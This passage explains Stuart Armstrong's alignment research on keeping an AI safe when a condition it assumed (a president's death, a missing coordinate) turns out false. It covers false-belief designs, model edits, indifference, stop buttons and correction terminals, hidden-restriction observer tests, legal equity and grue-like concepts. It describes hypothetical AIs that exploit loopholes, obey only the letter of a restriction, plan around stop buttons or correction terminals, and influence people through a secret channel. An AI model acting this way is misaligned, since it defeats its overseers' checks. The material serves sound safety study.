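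### Could anybody recognise success?

The most difficult objection came from a reader who argued that the problem is ill-posed. Extending an AI's niceness means modifying the AI, the reader said, and Armstrong had not specified which modifications would count. Armstrong replied that he was trying to work this out, and that the challenge was to do it without defining niceness.

The reader worried less about the programmers than about whoever had to judge their solution, because nobody can tell whether a method extends niceness without knowing what extending it means. Armstrong thought designers could extend niceness without knowing what it meant in this sense, and said he was working on a possible solution. The reader accepted that they might succeed without realising it, but asked how they would find out. The reader also claimed that even a definition of niceness would not settle what counts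 as extending it. This point is weaker, because designers who had a definition could require the AI to be nice in both cases.

Armstrong's reply is partly right, because people can preserve a quality that they cannot define. A clerk who knows no Greek can check a copy of a Greek poem against the original, letter by letter. If every letter matches, the copy is as beautiful as the original, even if the clerk cannot say what makes it beautiful. The clerk only needs to know what counts as an accurate copy. Similarly, designers could check an extension if they had a clear standard for what counts as behaving the same way in a different world.

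*grue bleen and natural categories* proposes part of such a standard. It tests whether a concept covertly depends on C using only how probabilities change as evidence comes in, so no notion of niceness is needed. An AI would count as extended if its values used only concepts that passed, which answers the complaint that Armstrong had not said what would count. However, the post finds no principled way to decide how close to a perfect score is close enough. *green emeralds grue diamonds* warns that the test's result also depends on facts about the world, which a powerful AI could change.

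Passing the test would not prove that the AI was nice, either. In Armstrong's story, the rules "launch a coup if the vice-president takes office" and "launch a coup if the country's leader is about to start a nuclear war" both lead to a coup on 2 April if the president dies, and neither mentions the death. But if the president lives and is the one about to start a nuclear war, only the second rule calls for a coup. Neither the AI's behaviour under C nor a ban on mentioning C can settle which rule is the nice one, so somebody has to decide.

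In the asteroid example, Alice's two aims, giving a correct coordinate and having a low impact, conflict in the actual world, as Armstrong acknowledged in the discussion of *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. An extension that preserved only the low impact would let the asteroid hit. The designers would call this a failure only because they already know that they want the Earth to survive.

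People can often recognise a failure like this, such as a pointless coup, without a definition of niceness, so simulations in which the president lives could expose some bad extensions. But a method that passed every simulation might still do harm that nobody had thought to look for.

Armstrong found the problem much harder than he had expected, and was not sure his eventual solution was sound. One difficulty was that designers cannot check every unusual case, even under C. At best, they can expect an AI that is nice except in situations that almost never occur under C, but some of those situations may be common under not-C. For example, an AI might be nice except when the president gives a speech on 3 April. It would never misbehave if the president had died, but might well do so within two days if the president had lived.

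## Hiding, denying or overwriting the fact that the condition is false

If the president's survival sets off the AI's bad behaviour, designers might try to stop the AI from acting on that fact. Armstrong considered and rejected three ways to do this: forbidding the AI to use C in its decisions, making it believe C whatever it sees, and replacing not-C with C in its model of the world just before it makes a prediction.

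### Forbidding the AI to use C

The simplest design bans any rule that makes a decision depend explicitly on whether the president has died (C). The AI still receives all its usual information, so its decisions can depend on newspapers. Suppose the front pages announce a death with probability 0.999 if the president has died and 0.001 otherwise. Then a rule to behave well only if the front pages announce the death has almost the same effect as the banned rule.

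Banning newspapers too would not be enough, because a president's death leaves many other traces. Flags fly at half-mast, the vice-president moves house and share prices fall. Ten independent signs, each only twice as likely under C as under not-C, together favour C by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. The AI could use any such combination as a substitute for C, so the designers would have to find them all.

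Even a perfect ban would fail, because it would rule out the safe coup rule, which depends on who is in office, but still allow the dangerous one, which depends only on the date.

### Making the AI believe C

In the next design, the AI sees everything but gives not-C a probability of zero. It learns by *Bayesian updating*, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Zero multiplied by anything is zero, so no evidence can persuade the AI that the president is alive. It has to explain everything it sees with a story in which the president is dead.

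Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 of the worlds where the president has died contains a cover-up. If there is a cover-up, a normal news report (one that treats the president as alive) has probability 1. If there is no cover-up, it has probability 0.001, because a newspaper might print an old story by mistake. Each normal report then multiplies the odds of a cover-up by 1,000.

| Normal reports seen | Odds of a cover-up | Probability of a cover-up |
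|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 2 | about 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 | about 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% |

The calculation assumes that newspapers make mistakes independently. If all three had copied one faulty agency report, they would count as a single report, and the AI would still think a cover-up unlikely. But the president is alive, so normal reports keep arriving from independent sources.

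An ordinary AI would not infer a cover-up from the same reports, because "the president is alive" predicts them just as well and is far more probable to begin with. The believing AI reasons correctly from its hypotheses, but they do not include the true one.

As the AI sees more evidence, it has to suppose a larger conspiracy. A few dishonest editors could explain the newspapers, but faking a president's public appearances would take an actor and a large complicit staff. When the AI searches for the conspirators and finds nobody, it concludes that they are more powerful than it thought. If it saw evidence that could not be faked under the laws of physics, it would doubt those laws.

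Even if the AI is still nice in the world it believes in, a secret organisation controls the press and the government there, so being nice might include seizing a television station to tell the public the truth. The designers also have little evidence of how the AI behaves in that world. If they had simulated the president's death 1,000 times, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the simulations contained a cover-up.

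*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* describes the same problem in a courtroom. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if the accused had not. A juror who took this literally would have to explain why the journalist mentioned a brawl that never happened and why the judge told the jury to disregard it. A conspiracy to frame the accused would explain both. The juror would then infer that the accused was innocent and acquit him, although the judge only wanted the jury to ignore one sign of bad character.

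The post proposes to fix this by changing some observations along with the fact. The juror should imagine a similar trial in which the journalist never mentioned the brawl. This requires a measure of how close each imagined world is to the actual one, which the post does not supply.

The remedy is to suppose something instead of believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a similar difference with two sentences about the 1963 assassination of President John F. Kennedy: "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've." We judge the first by keeping the evidence that Kennedy was killed, so someone else must have done it. We judge the second by imagining a different course of events, in which Kennedy might have lived.

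### Editing the model before each prediction

Daniel Dewey suggested a design in which the AI supposes C without believing it. The AI collects evidence and updates its models of the world normally. Just before a model makes a prediction, an automatic edit switches not-C to C. The AI's stored beliefs stay accurate, so a normal newspaper gives it no reason to suspect a cover-up.

Armstrong pictured the AI's records as a long list of data in which the edit changes a single entry, but that small change can imply a very different world. The other entries still come from the actual world, while the AI now reads the whole list as a description of a world where the president died. If the vice-president is certain to start a nuclear war in that world, the AI will use information from a peaceful country to decide what to do in a nuclear wasteland.

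In Armstrong's example, the AI wanders into a flower show and hears somebody discuss how hard it is to grow roses in southern Quebec. It notes that the soil there must be poor. It decides to write to the Third God-Emperor of America, who exists only in the AI's post-war world. Its advice is to give up the Quebec Anglican Protectorate, which must be misreporting its harvests.

Suppose the war would have destroyed Paris, and both the believing AI and the edited AI visit the intact city.

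| | AI that believes C | AI with an edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the intact city | Somebody has hidden the crater and put up fake buildings | None needed, since the city only supplies information about the crater |
| Response to an intact army barracks | Treats it as part of the deception | Digs under the "rubble" to see whether anything remains |
| Effect of further evidence | A larger conspiracy | More detailed plans for the wrong world |

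The believing AI is dangerous because it distrusts everyone who tells it the truth, and the edited AI because it acts as if the people around it were not there. An impact penalty would not help much, because an AI that calculated its penalty in the edited model, where the street is already a crater, would assign almost no penalty to demolishing the real street.

### When a false assumption is harmless

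A false assumption does little harm if the AI will see little evidence against it and little else depends on it. The president's death meets neither condition, but designers can sometimes choose a better assumption.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* uses a method close to Dewey's. An agent learns about the actual world, works out the best action in an altered model of it, and then takes that action in the actual world. In one design, the agent has an emergency stop button that works in reality but has no effect in its model, so the agent has no direct reason to keep people away from the button. It can still run a paperclip factory sensibly, because making paperclips hardly depends on whether the button works.

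Such an edit can still have wider effects because of how people react to it. In another design, people can correct the agent's goal through a terminal, but the agent plans as if their future corrections would change nothing. In earlier simulations of this kind of agent, the people in its model physically attacked it because they had no working terminal. This had complicated effects on the agent's behaviour in the actual world, where the terminal worked.

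The amount of contrary evidence matters too. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* asks the reader to assume that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. Most people can do this easily, but it is harder for a palaeontologist who has spent a career studying fossils that point to about 66 million. The post suggests that an expert could reason from a model like their own but without the expertise. An AI that works in the White House is an expert on whether the president is alive, and it would have to set aside much of the knowledge it needs for its job.

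In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong (2016) imagined an agent that always gives zero probability to Kennedy's assassination, and traced how it would respond as contrary evidence accumulated. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas that day, it would have sent the Secret Service home. Just after the shooting, it would have dismissed the films as fakes, the witnesses as deluded and the body as that of a twin or an actor.

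Over time, the agent starts to behave more normally. All its attempts to expose the conspiracy fail, so it stops expecting anyone to confess. It also expects the next piece of evidence to suggest that the assassination happened, because conspirators this thorough would have faked that evidence too.

With enough evidence, the agent gives up on the conspiracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a conspiracy starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and has a 90% chance of faking each clue. A miracle that would produce every clue starts with a probability of one in 10³⁰. After about 570 clues, the miracle is the more likely explanation. In Armstrong's version, the miracle is that Lee Harvey Oswald shot and missed, and at the same moment the president's head exploded from unrelated natural causes. The agent looks for other miracles, finds none, and concludes that this was a single miracle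 that will never happen again. It then expects almost the same future as somebody who accepts the usual story.

Armstrong told a commenter that the error from a false belief is largest after a moderate amount of investigation. Most people never need to know how Kennedy died, so a false belief about it would make little difference to them. Somebody who investigates a little starts to believe in extremely efficient government conspiracies, and with further investigation, in miracles generally. Only a massive investigation limits the belief to one miracle. Even then, the agent would answer wrongly if asked who killed Kennedy, and another commenter noted that this could harm the agent if the questioner punished wrong answers.

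This return to normal does not help the designers of a nice AI. Suppose their AI concludes that the president died but that, by a miracle, everything looks and works as if the president were alive. It then expects the president to give speeches and sign laws, just as an AI that knew the truth would. The designers know that their AI is nice after an ordinary presidential death, but that is little help in predicting what it will do now. As long as the false belief has much effect, it distorts the AI's view of the world, and once the distortion fades, the belief no longer controls the AI.

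A commenter asked whether the agent would ever question its own sanity. Armstrong replied that the agent can change its mind only by Bayesian updating, which cannot raise a probability of zero. Another commenter preferred an agent that could retrace its reasoning and undo mistakes, as people do. Such an agent would be safer in general, but it might also undo the belief its designers were relying on.

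A false assumption works best for an oracle that has not yet sent its answer. The oracle should act as if nobody will read the answer, but hold normal beliefs about everything that has happened so far. For an earlier event *B* and a later event *A*, Armstrong wants P(*B* | C) to be close to P(*B*), while P(*A* | C) can differ from P(*A*). Noise on a wire achieves this, and Armstrong calls such an event a *scrambling point*. An oracle's designers can build one in advance, whereas the Kennedy agent must discover one before it can make sense of its evidence. The method fails if the oracle sees a pattern in the noise and concludes that something unusual caused it.

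### Indifference after the AI sees that C is false

Armstrong's usual method, indifference, does not require a false belief, but two commenters argued that it leads to the same problem. If an AI acts exactly as though it believed C, it must also act as though it had drawn any conclusions that belief would lead to. Armstrong agreed that this happens once the AI has seen evidence against C, but stressed that the AI behaves as intended until then.

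The cover-up example shows why. Call the three normal news reports *E*. Only C-worlds affect the indifferent AI's choices, so what matters is how likely a cover-up is within those worlds:

P(cover-up | C, *E*) / P(no cover-up | C, *E*) ≈ 100,000

The overall probability of C does not appear in this ratio, so the ratio is the same for an AI that is certain the president is dead and for one that gives the death a one-in-a-billion chance. The indifferent AI would know that the president is almost certainly alive and would still look for the conspirators.

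An indifferent AI may also try to make C true, as Alice might by cutting Bob's wire. An AI with a fixed belief in C has no reason to do this. One commenter pointed out that, in the Kennedy example, an indifferent AI might search for unknown physics that would let it change the past. Such physics is extremely improbable, but so is a conspiracy that remains undetected after enough investigation.

An oracle can become dangerous when it notices that people have read its answer. Suppose the answer has twelve digits and C is the event that noise replaces them with random ones. The noise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of reproducing the same digits, and there is perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance that people can read the original through a secret channel. Before anybody reacts, both possibilities are too unlikely to affect what the oracle does. If it then sees people acting on its answer, it will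 behave as if the secret channel existed, at odds of about 1,000 to 1, and may try to influence people through it.

Armstrong's solution is to switch the oracle off or reset it before this point. A commenter noted that an oracle could also accept that people had read all its earlier answers, as long as it assumed that nobody would read the next one. An AI that works continuously in the world, such as the White House's account manager, is harder to protect because designers cannot reset it every time it sees evidence, such as a newspaper, that the condition is false.

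The choice of C can reduce the problem. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) recommended making the random event behind C very unlikely. Christiano replied that assuming an extremely improbable event can lead an AI to strange beliefs, and he preferred events with a reasonable chance of happening. Suppose C is the failure of a device, and the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that the device fails because the AI is wrong about the whole set-up. If the chance of an ordinary failure is one in a billion, the AI will act as if it were wrong about the set-up, because that explanation is 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary failure. If the chance is one in a hundred, an ordinary failure is 10,000 times as likely as the strange explanation.

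Designers can make a device fail more often, but they cannot make presidents die more often. Even if a president died every week, an AI that saw three normal news reports would still act as if a cover-up were 100,000 times as likely as mistakes by the newspapers, as long as cover-ups and newspaper mistakes stayed as rare as before.

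## Following the spirit of a restriction instead of its letter

Armstrong also looked for a way for an AI to know whether C holds without taking advantage of it. *The president didn't die* links the problem of extending nice behaviour to the difference between the letter and the spirit of a law. An AI that obeys only the letter of a restriction may stay safe only where the restriction applies, but one that obeys its spirit might stay safe elsewhere too. Armstrong's *Restrictions that are hard to hack* (2015) proposes a way to tell these two kinds of AI apart without first defining the spirit.

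### A child who knows when the parent will look in

A parent sends a child to play quietly in their room and warns that there will be checks. The child knows the parent well and expects one brief look at midnight. The child could play quietly the whole time, which Armstrong calls obeying the spirit of the law. Or the child could make noise until about 23:59, fall silent for two minutes and then start again, which obeys only the letter.

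Armstrong noticed that the noisy child gives the rule away. Suppose a neighbour knows that the parent looks in once, at one of six times from seven o'clock to midnight, and thinks each equally likely. (The six times are invented for illustration.)

| | Quiet all evening | Quiet only around midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the midnight check | Passes | Passes |
| Neighbour's probability that the check is at midnight | Stays at 17% | Rises to nearly 100% |
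| If the parent moved the check to eleven | Would still pass | Would fail |
| If the parent cancelled the check | Still sensible | Pointless |

The two minutes of silence are enough to show that something unusual happens at midnight, even if the neighbour doesn't know that the parent wants quiet, let alone why.

### Turning the idea into a test

Armstrong thought it unpromising to restrict an AI's behaviour directly, because a smart AI could behave in whatever way would fool its designers. He applied the idea to motives instead. In his set-up, an AI builds a subagent, chooses its goal and gives it some starting information. The subagent must comply with a restriction before it can do anything of consequence. It obeys the spirit of that restriction if three things are true:

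1. The subagent does not break the restriction.
2. Its goal and the information it receives would be much the same if the restriction were absent or slightly different, and it would expect to do about as well.
3. Somebody who studied its program, goal and information would find it very hard to work out what the restriction was.

For the second condition, Armstrong suggested using false thermodynamic miracles, as in the laser design, to define what it means for the restriction to be absent. For the third, he imagined a smarter AI searching for traces of the restriction, much as the examiner in his 2013 scheme searches the future for signs that an AI ever ran.

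The test does not make a bad goal safe. An AI could blow up the planet without breaking a rule about noise, and nobody could work out the rule from the result. The choice of restriction also matters. Suppose people ask an AI to cure cancer, on condition that nobody complains about its plans for 100 years. Killing everyone would satisfy the condition but reveal little about it, because it would satisfy many other conditions too. Armstrong thought a rule that human hearts must keep beating would be harder to get around. There are far fewer ways to kill everyone while keeping their hearts beating, and most of them would make the rule obvious. He conceded that an AI might still keep lobotomised bodies alive.

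Armstrong later added a counterexample in which every paperclip must contain gold. The AI could give its subagent the goal of making paperclips with a certain commercial value, and the subagent would find that gold was the best material. Or it could tell the subagent to leave the iron unpurified, so that each paperclip contains a few stray gold atoms. Neither goal mentions gold, and both approaches seemed valid to Armstrong, but they could lead to very different behaviour. If the customer wanted the paperclips as expensive gifts, only the first approach would be suitable. Armstrong concluded that the method did not seem to work as he had stated it.

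One commenter doubted that hiding the restriction achieved more than making the AI care about an unknown requirement. The parent could apply this idea by checking at a random time, which requires neither a neighbour nor a theory of what a rule reveals. Suppose the child gains 1 point from each hour of noise and loses 10 if caught, and the check is equally likely to fall in any of six hours. Each noisy hour then loses the child 10/6, or about 1.7 points on average, which is more than the 1 point gained, so the child stays quiet all evening.

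Random checks work only if they cover the right kinds of misbehaviour. A child who knows that the parent checks only for noise may quietly draw on the walls. To prevent this, the parent would have to include drawing in the possible checks, which requires knowing what the rule is for.

Armstrong replied that in his set-up the restriction is fixed, and only the observer is uncertain about it. But he added that the approach seemed "very wobbly" to him and that he no longer thought it had much potential.

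### Applying the test to Alice's robot

In his follow-up post on low-impact AI, Armstrong uses the test against the robot-building loophole, in which Alice builds a robot that is safe only if Bob's coordinate never arrives (C). He imagines a superintelligent observer who studies Alice's output, including the robot's program, and tries to discover that C mattered.

He suggested two versions of the observer's task. In one, the observer tries to work out that the difference between C and not-C mattered. In the other, it knows that Alice assumed some condition and tries to work out which. Alice would have to make the task too hard for the observer.

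This adds a third term to Alice's utility. Armstrong described the terms in words, but they could be written as

*U* = *u* − *μR*_C − *νD*

The first two terms are the usual goal score and the impact penalty, calculated under C. *D* measures how much the observer can learn about C from Alice's output, and *ν* is its weight.

A robot could give the coordinate if Bob is off and start a nuclear war if Bob is on. Its program would have to check whether Bob is on, so the observer would find C at once. A robot that always gives the coordinate and stops has no such check, and Armstrong expected its general caution under C to carry over to the actual world.

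A missing safety check is harder to judge. Suppose designers who expect a second robot nearby leave out collision checks 1% of the time, while designers who expect none leave them out 50% of the time. The omission then favours the hypothesis that Alice expected no second robot by 50 to 1, and *D* is large. If the figures were 40% and 50%, the ratio would be only 1.25 to 1, and the observer would learn almost nothing from the omission, although the actual robot might still need the check.

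A very strict version of the test would also block the useful behaviour. An ordinary low-impact AI would refuse to help deflect the asteroid, so an observer who knew about Alice's impact penalty and saw its robot aiming the laser could tell that Alice had assumed something unusual. The second version of the task allows for this, because the observer already knows that Alice assumed something. The assumption could be that the laser has no power, that the asteroid will miss anyway or that Bob's coordinate is missing, but the last is fairly easy to guess if the robot supplies only an x-coordinate. The designers would have to decide how good a guess to allow, and Armstrong gave no threshold.

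### The coup order

This paragraph applies the test to Armstrong's coup example, which he did not do himself. In that example, C is the president's death. The order "launch a coup on 2 April" does not mention the president, and the date is the same whether the president lives or dies, so it is not a covert reference to the death. If the observer only looks for references to C or its features, the order passes, although it is harmful if the president lives.

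On this reading of the test, the observer would object to the safe rule, "launch a coup if the vice-president takes office", and accept the dangerous one. The vice-president taking office is one of the main consequences of a president's death, so the safe rule mentions a feature of C.

An observer that knew more about the world might catch the dangerous order. Seeing a cautious AI schedule a coup against a peaceful government, it might realise that the AI expected the warmongering vice-president to be in charge by then. Suppose an AI that assumes the death would write this order nine times in ten, and one that doesn't would write it one time in a million. The first AI is then 900,000 times as likely to write the order, so the order fails the test.

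But this observer finds the order suspicious because it understands what a nice AI would normally do. The designers cannot supply that understanding, though a superintelligent observer might have gained it by studying people. If they could rely on the observer having it, Alice could simply predict whether the observer would consider the order nice, and they would have little need to hide C.

Even a well-informed observer would miss some harmful orders. An AI that assumes the president will be dead might schedule repairs to the presidential helicopter for 2 April, expecting the new president to stay in Washington that day. Somebody has to repair it at some point, so the observer would learn very little from the date. But if the president is still alive, they might urgently need the helicopter that day.

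The test works best against a robot that checks whether C holds and changes its behaviour accordingly. It is much weaker when the AI has already used C to choose a fixed instruction, because the robot can then follow the instruction without checking anything. Armstrong's later design in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* limits the terms that a robot's goal may use instead of relying on an observer.

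### How judges extend a rule by its purpose

Courts often have to apply a rule to a case that its author did not foresee. Aristotle gave the classic account in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws are general, but some matters are too varied for a general rule to always be right. When a law goes wrong for this reason, a judge should correct it by saying "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present", a correction Aristotle called *equity*. In the *Rhetoric*, he likewise tells judges to consider what the lawmaker meant more than what the lawmaker said.

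English charity law has a formal procedure for such cases, called *cy-près*, from a Norman French phrase that judges took to mean "as near as possible". If a charitable gift can no longer serve its purpose, a court may choose another purpose for the money. The *Charities Act 2011* requires the court to consider the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and whether the new purpose is suitable and effective in current circumstances.

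Lord Justice Lewison (2023), in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v Attorney General*, described how this developed. In 1643 Lady Campden left money to buy land that would yield £10 a year. Half was for the poor of Kensington, then a small village, and half was to apprentice poor boys from the parish. By 1881 Kensington was a wealthy part of London and the income was more than £2,000. The charity commissioners wanted to spend it on hospitals and schools as well, and some parishioners objected. The judges rejected the objection, and one said that keeping strictly to the letter would mean "defeating the spirit of Lady Campden's gift", because it would exclude most of the poor people she had wanted to help.

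The spirit of a gift also limits what a court may do. In 1873 a judge had to find a new use for money meant to free people imprisoned for debt. He refused to let it fund a school for the children of convicts, partly because he found no sign of an intention to help children or education. As Lewison put it, the court does not have a free hand to choose what it thinks is the best use of the money.

The Zedra case concerned a fund that the banker Gaspard Farrer started with £500,000 in 1928. He wanted it to grow until it could pay off Britain's national debt. By July 2020 the fund held about £512 million, which was only 0.026% of the debt of about £2,004 billion. The Attorney General proposed using the money to reduce the debt immediately, while the trustee proposed spending it on charitable causes across the country.

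To find the spirit of the gift, the judges read the trust deed and letters from the time, but they interpreted the donor's own explanation differently. In one letter, Farrer wrote that gifts to the nation of historic sites and works of art were common, while gifts to repay debt were rare. The High Court judge thought he was contrasting his own gift with gifts to the nation. Lewison thought he was contrasting a dull gift to the nation with more eye-catching ones.

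The designers in Armstrong's problem have less to work with than these judges, because they see what the AI does under C but aren't told why. If they were told that the AI launched a coup to stop a nuclear war, they could see that the coup had no purpose once the president survived. A judge can also fill gaps in the evidence with an ordinary understanding of what people want, such as why somebody would leave money to the poor. The designers have to do without that understanding.

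Equity can even conflict with his test. Aristotle compared an equitable decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the stone. An equitable AI would cancel the coup because the president had survived, so its program would have to respond to that fact or a consequence of it. But the test penalises the AI if an observer can tell that the president's death mattered.

### AI agents that follow the law

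Some legal scholars hope that AI systems can acquire the understanding judges use. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, recommended giving AI agents legal standards, such as a financial adviser's duty to act in a client's interests, in addition to precise goals. He imagined an AI that manages somebody's retirement savings. Its designers tell it to maximise expected wealth, and it makes extremely risky investments. They then tell it to maximise the chance of a comfortable minimum, and it builds up assets that look valuable on paper but would lose most of their value when sold. An adviser who understood the duty would know that the client wanted money to live on.

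Precise rules can be ambiguous too. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. Their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets when run on the same driving data.

Nay tested whether language models understood the adviser's duty, using questions drawn from US court opinions. The best model answered 78% correctly, while a model from 2020 answered 27% correctly, which was worse than guessing. These models are now long out of date. The test also measured only whether a model could recognise what the duty required, not whether it would act accordingly when it had something to gain by breaking it.

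More recent proposals address motives directly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposed designing AI agents to obey human laws, because capable agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts an agent that obeys to avoid sanctions with one that takes an "internal point of view", accepting the law as a reason for action. In theory, the second agent would obey even if nobody could punish it, and would try to serve a law's purpose as well as its wording. It resembles the child who stays quiet all evening, but the description does not explain how to train such an agent.

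*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats as an open research question how AI systems can obey both the letter and the spirit of the law. It suggests adapting legal rules of interpretation for AI, and names AI systems' legal reasoning ability as one of the main bottlenecks.

The same paper warns that existing laws may not be adequate for AI agents, because some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them with superhuman speed or on a vast scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Those rules were written for a world in which people do the trading, so human traders are the equivalent of C. An AI that wanted to follow the spirit of the rules would have to work out what the lawmakers would have said about a market full of AIs, which they may never have considered.

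## Limiting the AI to concepts that do not mention the condition

Armstrong's next approach limits which facts about the world the AI may take into account, and does not require it to understand a restriction's purpose the way a judge does. If the AI responded to nuclear wars and to who holds office, but never directly to whether the president has died (C), it might behave equally well whether or not C is true.

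### Restricting decisions

The approach uses a *Bayes network*, a diagram in which arrows run from events to the events that depend on them. An arrow leads from the president's death to a warmonger taking office, and another from there to nuclear war. The AI may base its decisions on these later events but not on the death itself.

This restriction looks safe. The AI is nice if the president dies, so it must respond nicely to the later events, and it would respond to them in the same way if the president lived. The restriction also allows the safe coup rule, because that rule depends on who takes office.

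The flaw is that the AI can decide to build a machine that uses C, even if the AI does not use C itself. For example, it could respond to some harmless event, such as a flower show, by building a machine that checks whether the president has died and acts differently depending on the answer. That machine may be nice only under C. Alice's robot exploited the same loophole.

### Restricting values

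Armstrong then applied the restriction to the AI's values. The AI can make any decision, but its utility depends only on which of the later events happen. If its machine starts a nuclear war while the president is alive, the AI loses as much utility as it would from any other nuclear war.

This also solves the coup problem. Suppose the AI loses 100 points for a nuclear war and 1 point for a coup. (The points are invented, as are the probabilities in the examples about war below.)

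| | President dies | President lives |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | −1 | −1 |
| No coup | −100 | 0 |

The AI launches a coup only if the president dies. It has no reason to follow the date rule in a world with no war to prevent.

But this works only if the variable labelled "nuclear war" really means nuclear war. Nothing so far rules out a variable *N* that means "nuclear war if C, peace if not-C".

| | Nuclear war | *N* |
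|---|---|---|
| President dies, war | True | True |
| President dies, peace | False | False |
| President lives, war | True | False |
| President lives, peace | False | True |

The two variables always agree if the president dies. An AI that loses 100 points whenever *N* is true therefore behaves perfectly in that case, but it tries to start a nuclear war if the president lives.

In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong's example of such a variable is "nuclear war XOR C". XOR means "exclusive or", so the statement is true if exactly one of its two parts is true. This variable is the opposite of *N* and causes the same trouble. Armstrong wanted to limit the AI to *natural categories*, variables whose definitions do not covertly refer to C, but it was difficult to define "covertly".

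### Grue and bleen

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a similar concept to show a problem with *induction*, drawing general conclusions from examples. He called a thing *grue* if somebody examines it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. *Bleen* is the same with the colours swapped.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has a notebook full of observations of green emeralds, all made before the chosen time. These emeralds are all grue as well, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald examined afterwards, which should be blue if it is grue.

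Designers who know only how their AI behaves under C are in the gemologist's position, because nuclear war and *N* fit everything they know equally well. Armstrong makes the connection explicit by defining grue with a condition instead of a time, so that an object is grue if it is green under C and blue under not-C.

We can't reject grue just because its definition contains an "or" and mentions a time, since that is true only in a language that starts with green and blue. In a language that starts with grue and bleen, "green" means "grue if examined before the chosen time, and bleen otherwise", so green is the concept that mentions a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two languages are symmetrical, so we can't use the form of a definition to decide which concepts to trust.

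The same is true of an AI's concepts. If *N* were one of its basic concepts, it would define nuclear war as "*N* if C, not-*N* if not-C". Designers who searched its definitions for mentions of C would reject the concept of nuclear war and accept *N*. Titelbaum (2010) argues in *Not Enough There There* that this dependence on language affects any account, however informal, of how to draw conclusions from evidence.

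### Simplicity, habit and nature

Another idea is to prefer simpler concepts, measuring simplicity by the length of a definition or computer program. But length also depends on the language, and Pruss (2014) argues that even the language of fundamental physics could favour the wrong concept. He imagines "nesitive charge", a grue-like mixture of positive and negative charge that depends on whether the year 3000 has come. Physics already has concepts for charge and for time since the Big Bang, so nesitive charge may be easier to define in physical terms than green.

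Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have made far more predictions about green things than about grue things, so "green" is better entrenched. If two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should choose the one with the better entrenched terms. An AI's designers could likewise limit it to concepts that people have long used in predictions, which would allow the concept of nuclear war and exclude *N*.

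This might also exclude useful new concepts. In *green emeralds grue diamonds*, Armstrong imagines a philosopher who proposes the concept of energy and is laughed at because it seems artificial to add together terms for an object's height, the square of its speed, its temperature, its composition and its mass. Goodman's theory can reduce this problem by letting a new term inherit entrenchment from related familiar terms. But an AI that had made predictions only about worlds where the president died would have as good a record with *N* as with nuclear war.

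Other philosophers hold that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language people speak. Schwarz, in *Naturalness and Projectibility II*, notes that David Lewis used natural properties to separate good extrapolations from bad ones. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected grue to people's innate ability to sort things into kinds. An AI may lack this ability, in which case somebody would have to tell it which properties are natural.

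Pruss (2021) suggested that, when we reason from evidence, we should measure a property's complexity relative to the properties we can directly observe. By this standard, green is much simpler than it is in the language of physics. Armstrong's solution also relies on what an observer can find out.

### A planet where diamonds are grue

Armstrong argued that a concept is natural only relative to a particular world. He imagined a planet, Chiron Beta Prime, with several small green suns that are always visible and a large blue sun that rises and sets. Emeralds always look green there, and sapphires always look blue. Diamonds look green while the blue sun is down and blue while it is up. If C means that the blue sun is down, diamonds are grue. (Armstrong's post labels the two cases the other way round, which by its own definition would make diamonds bleen.)

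Grue is a useful concept for the inhabitants, though bleen is as artificial to them as it is to us. They can identify a diamond by its hardness, and so know that it is grue without checking its current colour or the position of the sun. They have discovered the property we call white, the tendency to reflect both green and blue light.

On Earth, we can check an object's colour under a lamp indoors, and we can check the time on a clock. Neither result normally changes what we expect from the other. But we would hardly ever be confident that an object is currently grue while having no idea of its colour or the time. Armstrong's test relies on this difference.

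### The variance criterion

*grue bleen and natural categories* expresses the difference as a formula. For any yes-or-no variable *Z*, such as nuclear war, there are four possibilities, because C and *Z* can each be true or false. Ordinary evidence changes the probability of C or of *Z*, or of both separately. The test checks for another kind of evidence, which directly links the two.

Suppose all four possibilities start out equally likely. In the table, each piece of evidence makes some of them nine times as likely as the others. The last column, *L*, is the natural logarithm of the product of the first and fourth probabilities divided by the product of the second and third.

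| Evidence | C and *Z* | C, not *Z* | *Z*, not C | Neither | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Z* is probably true | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C is probably true | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C and *Z* are probably both true or both false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 4.39 |

Four probabilities that must add up to 1 can vary in three independent ways. Evidence about *C* accounts for one and evidence about *Z* for another, and neither affects *L*. Any change in *L* must therefore come from the third.

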